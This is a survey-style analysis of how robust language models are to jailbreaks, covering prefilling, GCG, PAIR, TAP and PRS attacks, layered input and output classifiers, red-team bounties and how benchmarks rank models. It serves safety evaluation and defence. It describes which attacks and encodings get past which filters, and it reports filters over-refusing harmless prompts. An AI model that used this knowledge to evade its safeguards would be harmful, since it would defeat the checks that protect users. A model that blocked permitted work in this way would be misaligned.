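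Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their pretrained versions. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each model's two versions differed in their next-token probabilities at each token of a set of harmful answers. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

They also showed that changing the opening of a model's replies is enough to make the model look safe. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 requests. When the researchers started its replies with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%.

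To deepen the safety training, researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 safety examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then turned into a refusal. They also included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

| Attack on the 330 requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
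| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model improved against all of these attacks, which supports the theory, but mismatched generalization explains the pattern equally well. The new examples closely resemble prefilling attacks, against which the model improved most, and contain none of GCG's odd strings.

Later work gives the theory some support. The staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training at positions 20 to 100 of the reply, and the model became more robust to prefilling. However, the method suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly at nearly every position, including the opening, so the added robustness could come from stronger training overall rather than from its depth.

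*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harmfulness becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. The signal was easiest to read when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A model may therefore have the information it needs to stop partway through, even if its training didn't teach it to.

Alignment depth alone does not determine robustness. If it did, GCG and PRS would rank models in the same order, because both search for a suffix that makes a compliant opening likely. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, Llama 3 8B was more robust than Llama 2 7B under GCG but less robust under PRS. PRS also uses a fixed template, which may exploit a different weakness. Shallow alignment explains even less about PAIR and TAP, which reword the request until the model produces a compliant opening on its own.

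### A proof about image classifiers

Robustness also depends on the attack in image classifiers, which attackers try to fool with a small change, or perturbation, that should not affect the correct label. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that in one simple setting no classifier can resist two particular types of perturbation at once.

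Each example in their setting has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$. The other $d$ features each carry a weak signal:

$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. One attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$. Another can make changes that add up to 2 in total, and can spend all of that on one feature. The theorem states that any classifier's error, averaged over the two attackers, is at least 50%. Always giving the same label does as well as that.

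For example, let $p_0$ be 95%, $d$ be 10,000 and $\alpha$ be 2, so that $\eta$ is 0.02.

| Classifier | Error when every feature changes slightly | Error when one feature changes a lot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only $x_0$ | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Adds up the weak features | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |

Changing every feature by 0.04 reverses the signal from the weak features but can't flip $x_0$. Changing a single feature by 2 is enough to flip $x_0$, but the same change to a weak feature hardly affects the sum of the weak features, which averages 200 when the label is +1.

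The conflict was milder on real photographs. Tramèr and Boneh's best model trained against both attack types kept an accuracy of 61.1% when the attacker could choose the worse type for each image. Without a conflict between the types, accuracy could have reached up to 66.2%. Most images were robust to both types or to neither, so some of the difficulty came from the image rather than the attack.

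The proof doesn't directly apply to language models. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their data are much simpler than real data. The proof also strictly limits how much an attacker can change an input, whereas a jailbreak can rewrite the whole request.

The most important difference is that their attackers target examples with either label, so a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time. Jailbreaks target only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would resist them all. A similar theorem for language models would therefore also have to require the model to answer harmless requests.

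Training experiments on language models have mostly found uneven improvements rather than losses. The closest case to the trade-off in the theorem is SafeRL, which was more robust than the original Qwen3-4B under PAIR at larger budgets but less robust under GCG.

### General robustness plus a term for each pair

A simple statistical model can describe robustness that is partly general and partly specific to the attack:

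$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}_{ma}) = s_a - g_m + u_{ma}$$

Here $s_a$ is the strength of attack $a$, $g_m$ is the general robustness of model $m$, and $u_{ma}$ is a term specific to that model and attack. The pair term $u_{ma}$ is positive when the attack works better on the model than $s_a$ and $g_m$ predict. The pair terms must average to zero for each model and for each attack, to keep them separate from $s_a$ and $g_m$.

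Model A is more robust than model B under attack $a$ when $g_A - g_B > u_{Aa} - u_{Ba}$. Suppose $g_A$ is 1, $g_B$ is 0, attack X has strength 0, attack Y has strength 1, and the pair terms $u$ favour A under X and B under Y by equal amounts.

| Size of each pair term | A under X | B under X | A under Y | B under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
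| 0.8 | 14% | 69% | 69% | 55% |

A is still more robust under both attacks when the pair terms are 0.3, but at 0.8 it is less robust under Y, so neither model is more robust under both. The order under Y reverses when the pair terms exceed 0.5, which is half the difference in general robustness.

The same calculation works for real models. A model's lead under an attack is the other model's logit minus its own. The average of its leads under two attacks reflects general robustness, and half the difference between them reflects the pair terms. The first row of the table uses Franco's measured rates, and the second uses HarmBench's.

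| Comparison | Lead under each attack | General part | Pair part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 over Opus 4.8 | 0.57 (TAP), 1.99 (PAP) | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B over R2D2 | −2.11 (GCG), 2.72 (TAP) | 0.30 | 2.41 |

For the two Claude models, the pair part is smaller than the general part, so ranking Fable 5 first makes sense for these two attacks. For Llama 2 and R2D2, the pair part is eight times as large as the general part, so an average ranking would hide nearly everything a buyer needs to know.

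With many models, suppose general robustness has variance $\tau^2$ and the pair terms are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected correlation between the logits under two attacks is then

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Across HarmBench's 19 open models, GCG and TAP have a correlation of 0.42, which would mean that the pair terms vary about 1.4 times as much as general robustness. GCG and AutoPrompt have a correlation of 0.82, which would put the ratio at only about 0.2. Both ratios are rough because the calculation treats rank correlations as ordinary ones and counts random error as part of the pair terms. But the large difference suggests that similar attacks share much of their pair terms, so ranking models separately for each attack family makes more sense than ranking them once overall.

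Few researchers have fitted such a model to jailbreak data. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) comes close, with terms for the language model, the attack strategy, and the combination of language model and prompt format (text alone or text with images). It lacks the term that matters here, for the combination of language model and strategy. The prompt effects had a standard deviation of 1.92 on the logit scale, about the size of Fable 5's lead under PAP. Researchers who compare results from different prompts could therefore easily mistake a difference in prompts for an effect of the model-strategy combination.

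The system prompt can also matter. Park and colleagues found that the effect of a persona depended on both the model and the attack, so a fuller equation would need a term for all three.

### Evidence of shared structure

If general robustness is substantial, a tester should be able to predict a model's overall ASR from a few responses. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tried this in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, using 79 models and 2,622 prompts, taken mostly from the last messages of MultiBreak's conversations. They turned each model's responses into vectors and placed models with similar responses close together on a map. They then predicted a new model's ASR from its neighbours.

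The map was compared with a Rasch model, which is the equation above without the pair term, applied to individual prompts instead of attacks. Given five responses from a new model, the Rasch prediction of its ASR was off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Combining that prediction with the map and the model's ASR on the five prompts reduced the error to 10.8 points. Maps built from responses to harmless prompts worked about as well as those from a typical category of harm, so a model's general way of responding helps predict its robustness.

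The study is good evidence of shared structure across topics, but not across attacks. Its prompts cover different kinds of harm but all come from one benchmark. A model could have a predictable average on that benchmark and still rank very differently under GCG. General robustness also depends on the system prompt, not just the weights. When Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, its ASR ranged from 22% to 80%.

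Factor analysis estimates how many underlying dimensions are needed to explain a table of scores. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. They labelled the three factors as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

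The 47% understates how well a single factor might describe refusal, because the suite also includes tests of truthfulness and over-refusal. Scores on HarmBench's plain requests and on SORRY-Bench, a similar benchmark, had a correlation of 0.89. Some of the apparent structure may come from the scoring methods, since the three factors also match those methods. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, while simple text matching scored both benchmarks in the contextual-harm factor.

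Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, which compares models' scores across 11 attacks. Three principal components explained 89% of the variation in scores among 65 models trained to forget hazardous biology, and 96% among nine models, most of which had extra refusal training. They conclude that robustness has few dimensions.

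That conclusion may not hold for other models, because all of these models came from Llama 3 8B, and 64 of the 65 were successive checkpoints from only eight training methods. Six of the attacks changed the model's weights or activations instead of the prompt. With nine models there can be at most eight components, so the first three would explain at least 37.5% of the variance even if the attacks had nothing in common. Even if three dimensions are enough to describe the results, a single ranking would require one dimension to be enough.

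### Testing the theories against known reversals

R2D2 resists GCG but not TAP. This fits mismatched generalization best, because R2D2's adversarial training used only strings generated by GCG. A general shift towards refusal should have helped against both attacks.

Fang and colleagues found GPT-5.1 far weaker than GPT-OSS-120B against requests written as code or another formal structure. The cause could be competing objectives, if OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 harder to carry out structured requests, or mismatched generalization, if OpenAI included more structured requests in GPT-OSS-120B's safety data. The published results fit both explanations equally well.

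Activations give some evidence that the two theories explain different attacks. In Chua and colleagues' measurements, the model still represented the request as harmful under the persona attack, which fits competing objectives, but mostly did not under the code disguise, which fits mismatched generalization better. PAIR does not fit either theory neatly.

Training on the missing format can help separate the theories. If the problem is a gap in the safety data, a few examples should fix it without making the model refuse many more harmless requests. If the problem is a conflict between objectives, robustness should improve only as the model refuses more harmless requests.

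Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment with past-tense requests shows signs of both. Including a very small share of refusals in the fine-tuning data prevented most of the attacks that had previously succeeded, and the model refused only a few more harmless requests. Stopping the attack completely made it refuse many more.

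## Deployed systems: the model alone and the model behind safety filters

Most people use commercial models through products in which other software can block the prompt or the reply. A jailbreak has to get past this software as well as the model's safety training. Adding the same filter to two models can reverse which one is more robust, because a filter catches some kinds of harmful reply more often than others.

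### Four layers of protection

| Layer | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Reads the prompt and can block it | Before the model replies |
| The model's own refusal | Declines the request, as safety training taught the model to do | Usually at the start of the reply |
| Output classifier | Reads the reply and can stop it | While the model writes, or just after |
| Account monitoring | Looks for misuse across many conversations and can lead to restrictions or a ban | Later |

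OpenAI describes its own safeguards in much the same way, as refusals by the model, classifiers around it and later detection of misuse. OpenAI also says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk. A researcher who sends thousands of attack prompts from one account may therefore face a stricter system than an ordinary user does. Luo and Han cite such differences between accounts as one reason they left the strongest commercial models out of most of their tests.

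In a single exchange, harmful text reaches the user only if the input classifier passes the prompt ($I$), the model complies ($M$) and the output classifier passes the reply ($O$). The probability of this is

$$P(I, M, O) = P(I)\times P(M \mid I)\times P(O \mid I, M)$$

Suppose a developer puts the same output classifier behind two models, with no input classifier. Under one attack, model A rarely complies, but when it does, it replies in an encoding that the classifier often can't read. Model B complies twice as often, but in plain English.

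| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of the model alone | 10% | 20% |
| Share of harmful replies that the classifier misses | 60% | 10% |
| ASR of the whole system | 6% | 2% |

Model A can be more robust than model B on its own but less robust when both are deployed behind safety filters. The order can also reverse when only one model has a filter, which may have happened with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in Franco's tests.

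Multiplying the failure rates of a system's layers gives the failure rate of the whole system only if the layers fail independently, so that a prompt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Three layers that each fail against 10% of attacks would together fail against 0.1% if their failures were independent, but against 10% if they all failed on the same prompts.

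### Nine defences on 49 models

Shen and colleagues tested nine defences on the models in PandaBench. All nine lowered the average ASR, but none was best on safety, cost and output quality together. The models' rates generally fell by a third to a half, and the most vulnerable models benefited most. Even so, these defences make up for only part of the difference between models. Halving DeepSeek-R1's rate would leave it above 10%, while GPT-4o's is below 3% with no defence.

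The stronger defences tended to have worse side effects. Some lowered the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%, and some used up to five times as many tokens. A perplexity filter preserved quality but gave weaker protection. Paraphrasing each prompt before the model reads it was a reasonable compromise. Requests about malware, fraud and privacy remained harder to defend against than other requests.

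### Combining defences

PandaBench's published results don't give readable numbers for each pairing of attack and defence. Luo and Han do, for 11 defences that block prompts, modify prompts or block replies. They started with 15 but dropped four that lowered the quality of ordinary answers more than others of the same kind. They measured ASRs on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 under five attacks. These were PRS, DSN, ReNeLLM, refusal suppression (which forbids the usual wording of a refusal) and SeqBreak (which places the request in a series of other tasks). The table gives the results for Vicuna. Utility is the quality of answers to ordinary requests, averaged over three other models.

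| Defence | PRS | DSN | Refusal suppression | SeqBreak | ReNeLLM | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 94% | 100% | 91% | – |
| Perplexity filter on prompts | 100% | 1% | 94% | 100% | 94% | 8.9% |
| Prompt Guard on prompts | 0% | 60% | 0% | 57% | 94% | 0.8% |
| WildGuard on prompts | 0% | 3% | 2% | 23% | 60% | 9.6% |
| Self-reminder added to the prompt | 100% | 59% | 82% | 96% | 92% | 6.7% |
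| Llama Guard on replies | 6% | 13% | 4% | 97% | 39% | 4.1% |
| WildGuard on replies | 24% | 14% | 9% | 65% | 38% | 6.8% |
| Three-stage combination | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 9.2% |

No single defence works best against every attack. The perplexity filter stops nearly all of DSN's odd strings but does nothing against PRS, probably because a long, fluent template surrounds the PRS suffix. The ranking of two defences can also reverse between attacks. Compared with Prompt Guard, Llama Guard lets through 55 points less of ReNeLLM but 40 points more of SeqBreak.

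The three-stage combination uses two classifiers on the prompt, the self-reminder, and three classifiers on the reply. It cut the ASR by an average of 97.4% over both models and all five attacks. It also added about two seconds to each response and needed guard models with 43 billion parameters in total. A lighter pair, Prompt Guard and WildGuard on prompts, cut the ASR by 86.7% with no added delay, but ReNeLLM still succeeded 43% of the time on Vicuna and 57% on GPT-3.5.

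The benefits mostly carried over to two newer models and a new list of requests. On GPT-5.4-mini, the three-stage combination stopped all five attacks, including PRS, which had succeeded on 74% of requests. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it stopped every attack except SeqBreak, whose success rate fell from 99.5% to 16.5%. But the combination also blocked about 8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the lighter pair and none without a defence. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, so attacks designed to beat these defences might do better.

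A defence can also separate two models that are similarly vulnerable without it. The DSN attack succeeded on 93% of requests against Vicuna and 94% against GPT-3.5. With the self-reminder, a text that asks the model to respond responsibly, the rates were 59% for Vicuna and 3% for GPT-3.5. This defence helps only as much as the model follows the text.

The same data show roughly whether the input and output classifiers fail independently. With the self-reminder in place, SeqBreak succeeded on 96% of requests against Vicuna. Adding two input classifiers lowered this to 17%, and adding two output classifiers instead lowered it to 56%. If the two pairs failed independently from request to request, the success rate with both would be about 10%. Luo and Han measured 9%. The comparison is approximate because each request had 36 tries.

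Without the self-reminder, the published rate with both pairs is 20%, no better than the 19% with the input classifiers alone. That row of results probably contains an error. It has PRS succeeding on 3% of requests, although the input classifiers alone had stopped it completely, and adding classifiers can't let more prompts through. The 20% is therefore weak evidence that the two pairs failed on the same requests.

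### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence about filters built for a commercial product. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier for prompts and another for replies. They began with a "constitution", an ordinary-language list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote training examples for each kind, and the team varied them by translating, paraphrasing and adding known jailbreaks. The reply classifier estimates at every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, so it can stop the model partway through.

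The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with about the same detail as an unprotected model's.

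The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use, so the team built a second version, trained to block information on chemical weapons. In automated tests of this version, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38% of real user traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, which was stricter than the version these figures describe.

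Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. Some replies look harmless without the prompt. The exchange classifier needed more compute, so the team added a low-compute first stage that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier.

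In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's own activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe also helps because it makes different mistakes from the other classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, the scores of the probe and the external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, as expected when classifiers fail more independently.

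Red teamers tested all four systems with eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
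|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The large reduction in cost is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, but they would produce one or none about 15% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A difference from the oldest system that large in their favour would arise by chance only about one time in 20. The team also changed the questions and the payments between tests, and the systems protected different Claude models.

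Most of the fall in refusals since 2025 doesn't come from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Nobody found one for the two-stage system without a probe during its paid contest either, but experts outside the contest later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

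### Safeguards on the 2026 models

Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers one model that the company released as two systems. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A robustness ranking could therefore list the same weights at two different positions.

Anthropic also matches its filters to what each model can do. In the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic says the model is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so its safeguards are similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A less capable model may therefore be easier to jailbreak on cyber requests because its filters are lighter, even if its safety training is just as good.

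Anthropic has published a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. SecurityBrief UK reports that the system blocks prohibited activities, such as making ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" such as penetration testing, which has legitimate uses. The system treats low-risk dual use and benign work differently.

Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, according to Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after the launch, but Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic redeployed the model on July 1 after a 19-day suspension over a jailbreak, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak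 Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). The company also proposed a five-level scale for jailbreak severity, which might help with disputes about what counts as a jailbreak.

Filters may provide much of a deployed system's robustness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59%. Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,500 attempts. OpenAI had strengthened the classifiers around GPT-5.6, and they probably stopped many attacks that the model itself would not have refused. The two tests used different attacks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

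Experts who could adapt their attacks did break GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI patched the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, which worked on every harmful request OpenAI supplied. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, so their fixed attacks missed weaknesses that experts could find.

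Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse in the same test. Timm and colleagues found 18 universal jailbreaks for it among 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 231 among 500 combinations guided by experts. For xAI's Grok 4.5, they found 63 and 385. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one by random search would cost an attacker about $278 for Gemini and $58 for Grok. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it would cost more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists.

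Grok's robustness also varies across areas of misuse. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, it found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Either a new filter for biology or new safety training on that topic would produce this pattern.

### How long experts need

When success rates are close to zero, the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is a more informative measure. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the older system in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from one successful attack on each system. A novice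 would probably need far longer.

The improvement doesn't extend to every system or every kind of harm. AISI found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Within a single system, experts needed much longer to find jailbreaks for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker puts that time at about five hours for one model and stresses that the figure applies to a narrow category of requests.

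AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Panfilov and colleagues found a clearer link between capability and robustness, but they used four common attacks, whereas the contest had human attackers target models working as agents.

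### What a ranking of systems measures

A filter that targets only some harms may have little effect on a general benchmark. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests in every category, and a tenth of the requests concern biological weapons. A perfect filter for that category lowers the overall ASR only to 18%. On a benchmark made up entirely of questions about biological weapons, the same filter lowers the ASR to zero. A single average can therefore hide a large difference in protection between the filtered category and the others.

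For harms that a filter covers, a ranking of systems may mostly reflect the strength of their filters. Cunningham and colleagues treat classifier strength as the main factor in a system's robustness, which is why they compared classifiers that protected different models. If they are right, such a ranking provides little evidence about how well each model's safety training generalizes.

Tests through a company's API usually measure the model and its filters together, while tests on downloaded weights measure the model alone. AISI points out that anyone with the weights can switch off filters supplied with the model. Users of a hosted service can't, so the same model may rank differently depending on which kind of attacker the test represents.

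Developers can help testers examine the parts of a deployed system separately. OpenAI, for example, gave AISI versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and it switched off selected protections during tests of its biological safeguards. Running the same attacks on two models, with and without their filters, would show whether the filters change which one is more robust, but outside researchers can't do this with most commercial systems.

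## Choosing the attacks in a benchmark and keeping them current

When the order of models depends on the attack, whoever chooses the attacks has some influence over which model ranks first. This influence is greatest in small benchmarks and between models with similar averages. It also changes over time, because developers can train their models against published attacks.

### What one attack can change

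Luo and Han tested 19 attacks on six models and chose five to represent the rest: PRS, DSN, refusal suppression, SeqBreak and ReNeLLM. For four of the models, the table gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) over those five attacks, calculated from the published rates, with each model's rank in brackets. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 rank below these four in every column.

| Target model | All five attacks | Without PRS | Without DSN |
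|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% (1) | 20.5% (1) | 31.0% (1) |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% (2) | 59.0% (2) | 58.0% (3) |
| Llama 2 | 59.2% (3) | 73.5% (4) | 49.8% (2) |
| Llama 3 | 73.4% (4) | 66.8% (3) | 84.3% (4) |

Llama 2 ranks second, third or fourth depending on which attack a tester leaves out. A tester could defend leaving out DSN, because three of its five suffixes came from Llama 2 itself. Dropping any of the other three attacks doesn't change the order of these four models. Claude stays first if the tester drops any single attack, but it loses first place when only PRS and refusal suppression remain. On those two attacks, Llama 2 averages 10.5%, GPT-4o 23.5% and Claude 26%.

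Suppose model B's mean ASR over $k$ attacks is $D$ points higher than model A's, and its ASR under one of those attacks is $d$ points higher. Without that attack, the difference between the means is

$$D' = \frac{kD - d}{k-1}$$

The order reverses if $d$ is greater than $kD$. Llama 3's mean is 14.2 points higher than Llama 2's, so one attack has to separate them by more than 71 points to reverse the order, and PRS separates them by 98.

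Rankings in larger benchmarks are harder to reverse. In Jailbreak Foundry, GPT-5.1's mean over 30 attacks is about 20 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B's, so $kD$ is about 611. Each attack can contribute at most 100 points, so a tester would have to remove at least seven to reverse the order. GPT-4o (74.5%) and Qwen3-14B (71.4%) are much closer. Removing one attack with a gap of more than 93 points could reverse their order, as could removing a few attacks with smaller gaps.

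### Coverage, strength, cost and access

One way to choose attacks is to cover as many families as possible. The 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced fill 12 of the 20 combinations of four search methods and five ways of packaging the request. The coverage is uneven, since 11 attacks put the request in a story or other context and 11 disguise it, but only three write it as code or another formal structure. Those three attacks, under which GPT-5.1 has a high ASR, therefore get a tenth of the weight in its mean ASR. They would get a fifth if each kind of packaging had the same weight. The better weighting depends on what real attackers use, and research papers are a poor guide to that.

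To cover a range of strong attacks, Luo and Han sorted their attacks into five groups of similar methods and kept one or two effective attacks from every group except the templates that give the model a persona. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the three persona templates succeeded on at most 1% of requests, while plain requests succeeded 7% and 5% of the time, respectively.

That choice makes sense for a benchmark of new models, but it hides a difference between older ones. One of the persona templates still succeeded on 99% of requests against Vicuna and 64% against GPT-3.5. The five chosen attacks have nearly the same average success rate against both models, 95.6% for Vicuna and 96.2% for GPT-3.5. Adding that template as a sixth attack makes the average for GPT-3.5 more than five points lower than for Vicuna.

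The strongest attacks aren't always the most useful for ranking models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a failed attack should change a tester's view of whether a model is safe. If the attack succeeds with probability $q_1$ on an unsafe model and $q_0$ on an acceptably safe one, each failure provides

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

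bits of evidence. With rates of 90% and 10%, one failure provides 3.17 bits. With rates of 90% and 85%, it provides only 0.58 bits, and if both rates are 90%, it provides none. In Luo and Han's results, SeqBreak has the highest mean ASR of all 19 attacks, but it succeeds on at least 97% of requests against five of the six models. It shows that Claude is more robust than the others and almost nothing about how the others compare.

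Limits on cost and access tend to exclude the same kinds of attack. Luo and Han's rules exclude multi-turn attacks, and FAR.AI left out attacks that search against the live target. FAR.AI also publishes a minimum standard, a list of attacks that a leading model should withstand. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard is based entirely on defences that other developers already use. It can therefore show which developers have fallen behind their peers, but not which model would best resist an attack that nobody can yet stop.

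### How attacks age

The persona templates have probably become less effective with age. Luo and Han attribute the templates' failure on newer models to safety training against fixed personas. That would explain why the templates do worse than plain requests, since a model that has learned to recognise a template may refuse any request written in it. The later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in HarmBench shows the same pattern with templates from the internet.

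A low attack success rate under an old attack may mean only that the developer has seen that attack. Kaur argues that passing a test is evidence of safety only if the result generalises beyond the prompts in the test. To check this, a tester could write new attacks that exploit the same weakness and compare the results. If the old attack fails and the new ones succeed, the model has probably learned the old attack's template.

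Resistance to familiar attacks still has some value, because real attackers also use published methods. But an old set of attacks can favour hosted models, and models released after the attacks, over equally well-trained models that came out earlier. A company can retrain a hosted model or add a filter after an attack appears, while copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded don't change.

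Attackers can also benefit from familiarity with a model. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard based on human-written prompts, notes that its red teamers had practised most on Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Those models may look safer if they were trained on similar attacks, or less safe if the red teamers had learned their weak points.

### Four ways to maintain a benchmark

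JailbreakBench relies on researchers to submit attacks. Chao and colleagues fixed the requests and the scoring but not the attacks, because they expected attackers to adapt to each defence. They store each attack prompt with the model's response, the judge's verdict and the number of queries, so that others can check the results or reuse the prompts. They also suggest that developers train models on the stored prompts, which helps improve the models but makes those prompts less useful as a test.

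This approach works only while people keep submitting attacks. As of August 2025, the project's code had last changed on 4 April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The project's original collection covered GCG, PAIR, PRS and templates from a website, all dating from 2024 or earlier.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, wants its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark to become a common standard. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5, which applies publicly known attacks to requests from an existing safety test. The text attacks use templates, encodings or optimised strings. The same evaluator scores the responses with and without the attacks, and the main result is

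$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models tested scored as well under attack as without one.

The gap alone is a poor way to rank models, because a model that is already unsafe without an attack has little room to get worse under one. In HarmBench, for example, Zephyr complied with 65.8% of bare requests and 66.5% under TAP, a gap of less than one point. R2D2 went from 14.2% to 60.8%, a gap of almost 47 points, yet it was the safer model in both tests. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by also giving each system separate grades with and without attacks.

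The current AILuminate release, which isn't meant for ranking named models, covers only open-weight models and keeps their names secret, so outsiders can't check whether the models' ranking changes from one attack to another. Its requests come from the safety test's practice set, which developers can use while building their systems, rather than the official set, which MLCommons keeps hidden. The team had planned version 1.0 for early 2026, but in June 2026 MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

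Scale AI paid ten full-time red teamers to write 1,000 prompts, and 91.5% of the prompts weren't aimed at any particular model. This reduces the bias that arises when testers reuse prompts made on one of the models they are comparing. A staff member who hadn't seen any of the models' responses selected the prompts, and three specialists had to agree before a response counted as highly harmful.

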